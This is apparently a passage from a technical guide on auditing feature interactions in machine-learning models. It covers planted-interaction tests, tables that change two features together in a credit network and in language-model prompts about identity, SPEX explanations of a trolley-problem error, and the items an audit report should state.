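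Correlated inputs need a separate test with a planted interaction. Gao and Sun planted an interaction between two features and added a noisy copy of each feature, correlated at 0.9 with the original. Their replication method, LENS, returned the planted pair and two pairs involving copies in 19 of 20 runs when it used boosted trees. With neural networks, it returned only the planted pair in 56 of 60 runs. The extra interactions were present in the trees, at about a seventh of the planted one's strength, so an auditor of those trees should report them too.

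The result also depends on the rows the auditor uses. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) computed H for boosted trees fitted to data with known interactions. The true pairs ranked first in the main calculation. In another that used 100,000 rows, or 5% of the data, two false pairs had an H of 1. An auditor who ran a planted test with these settings would have learned not to trust scaled H.

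A test with a planted interaction only covers that kind of interaction. A method that finds a product of two features with strong main effects may still miss $x_1x_2x_3$ among 100 features. The auditor should plant several kinds, including a threshold rule, a three-way product and an interaction that occurs in a small share of the rows.

### Changing the features together

The most direct way to confirm an interaction is to change the two features separately and together, keeping everything else the same. Suppose the audit of a credit network reports an interaction between debt and irregular income. The auditor takes 1,000 applicants who were not used in the search and runs the network on each one with all four combinations of low or high debt and regular or irregular income, for a total of 4,000 network calls. The table shows the average predicted risk of default for each combination.

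| | Regular income | Irregular income | Effect of irregular income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| High debt | 15% | 27% | +12 points |
| Effect of high debt | +5 points | +13 points | difference: +8 points |

If the two features' effects simply added up, applicants with both would have a predicted risk of 10 + 4 + 5 = 19%. The network predicts 27%, so the interaction is 8 percentage points. Re-estimating the interaction on new applicants helps because a search through many pairs tends to pick those whose estimates happen to be too high.

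The conversion from log-odds to probabilities may cause part of this interaction. For a single applicant with these four predictions, additive effects on the log-odds scale would give a risk of about 20.5% for the combination. The conversion would then account for 1.5 of the 8 points, and the way the network combines the features would account for the other 6.5.

The auditor should also look at the interaction for each applicant, since an average can hide opposite effects. An interaction of +20 points for half of the applicants and −4 for the rest still averages 8. A third feature probably separates the two groups, and testing it requires a table with all eight combinations of the three features.

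Rahul and colleagues used such tables to test combinations of identities in 13 language models, changing only two labels in each description. As a baseline, they made two small changes that they did not expect to interact, from "adult" to "senior citizen" and from "middle class" to "upper middle class". The interaction between these changes was small. Changing "man" to "transgender person" and "heterosexual" to "queer" produced an interaction about five times as large, and it appeared in all 13 models.

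Auditors can also change features directly to test combinations that are too rare for a search. In the main data, many combinations of caste and class had fewer than 50 descriptions, so Rahul and colleagues could not test them. When they changed caste from Brahmin to Dalit and class from rich to poor working class, the interaction exceeded the yardstick in 12 of the 13 models.

The results of such tests can depend on how the prompts are worded. In the main data, the models rated queer transgender people as less anxious than the separate effects of the two labels would predict, but this effect weakened or disappeared in most models after Rahul and colleagues reworded the prompts. An auditor of a language model should recompute the table with several wordings.

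Changing the inputs also shows only what affects the network's output. Janizek and colleagues caution that an interaction can be causal for the model without being causal in the world. The table for the credit network, for example, doesn't show that borrowers with high debt and irregular incomes default more often.

### The trolley problem

Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to a variation on the trolley problem that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini usually got wrong. In the original problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people. In this version, the trolley is already heading away from them, and pulling the lever might strain the person who does it. The model had to answer "True or False: You should not pull the lever." The correct answer is "True" because there is no reason to pull it, but the model answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

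To explain these errors, Kang and colleagues masked words in the question and measured the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". SHAP, which gives each word a separate score based on Shapley values, attributed the errors mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original dilemma, where these words also appear.

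Butler and colleagues later tested both explanations by replacing the words with synonyms.

| Words replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| none | 8% correct |
| "trolley", with words such as "tram" or "streetcar" | little change |
| both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" | almost no failures |
| only "pulling" and "lever" | not reported |

The test is convincing partly because it changed words in a different way from the search. SPEX had replaced words with a marker for an unknown word, which breaks the sentence, while the test used synonyms, which leave a normal question with the same meaning. The interaction is therefore unlikely to be just a reaction to broken text.

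The last row would help show whether all four words matter. If replacing only "pulling" and "lever" also removed the failures, the model's mistake would depend on those two words, and "trolley" might be irrelevant. If replacing them changed little, the four words would act jointly, as SPEX indicated. Fully confirming a four-way interaction would require testing all 16 combinations of original and replaced words, with enough repeated answers for each to estimate the failure rate.

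The explanation also doesn't carry over to other models. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, answered the same question correctly 11.8% of the time, but SPEX found different interactions. One was among the words "you haven't yet" in the last sentence, which says that the person hasn't stretched. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it gives a reason not to pull the lever.

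Agreement with human judgement is weaker evidence than such a test. One example is SPEX's match with the sentences that people had marked for HotpotQA questions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that those annotations are a flat list and don't show how the marked parts combine. A model could use each marked sentence separately and still match the list.

### What an audit report should state

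To judge a reported interaction, a reader needs to know how the auditor measured it and what else the audit could have found. The next table gives example entries for a credit network with 20 features.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output scale | Predicted probability of default, in percentage points. Log-odds results are given separately. |
| Reference data | 500 applicants drawn at random from the last six months. |
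| Fidelity | Boosted trees reach an R² of 0.97 on 10,000 new queries. A model with only main effects reaches 0.85. |
| Orders searched | All 190 pairs, and the 10 triples among the five features with the highest one-against-all H. |
| Error control | Unscaled H of at least 1 point in each of ten samples of rows. No test of whether the interactions exist among borrowers in general. |
| Sensitivity | The audit found 19 of 20 planted pairwise interactions of 1.5 points. |
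| Interactions it could not have found | Groups of four or more features, triples outside the top five, and interactions that appear only for applicants over 70, whom the reference data do not include. |

The output scale can change the main conclusion. Rahul and colleagues found interactions in 3.0% of combinations when they summarised the answers as nine personality and health scores, but in 7.5% when they used the individual answers. A report that gives only one of these figures should explain the choice.

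The report should describe the reference data in enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation, including the dates, the population and any rows the auditor excluded. For text, it should also state how the auditor masked the words and which number the auditor used to summarise the model's output.

Fidelity matters only if the interactions come from a surrogate. In that case, the auditor should report fidelity beside the score for main effects alone and list the queries used for testing.

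The minimum size that counts as an interaction can affect the rate of false reports more than the significance level does. When Gao and Sun lowered this minimum from 2% to 1% of the spread in predictions, the share of runs on additive data that produced a false report rose from 6% to 33% for boosted trees and from 7% to 45% for networks. Changing the significance level from 1% to 20% didn't change any of the lists for their artificial data. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that an interaction is "significant at 5%" unless the report also gives the minimum size.

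The last entry in the table should be specific to the audit. If the auditor used only pairwise H, the entry should mention interactions that average out over a third feature. If the auditor used only real rows, the entry should name the combinations of values missing from those rows. A lender can rely on an entry such as "no interaction above 1.5 points between age and any other single feature, for applicants aged 20 to 70", and can see from it that a 75-year-old applicant falls outside the audit.
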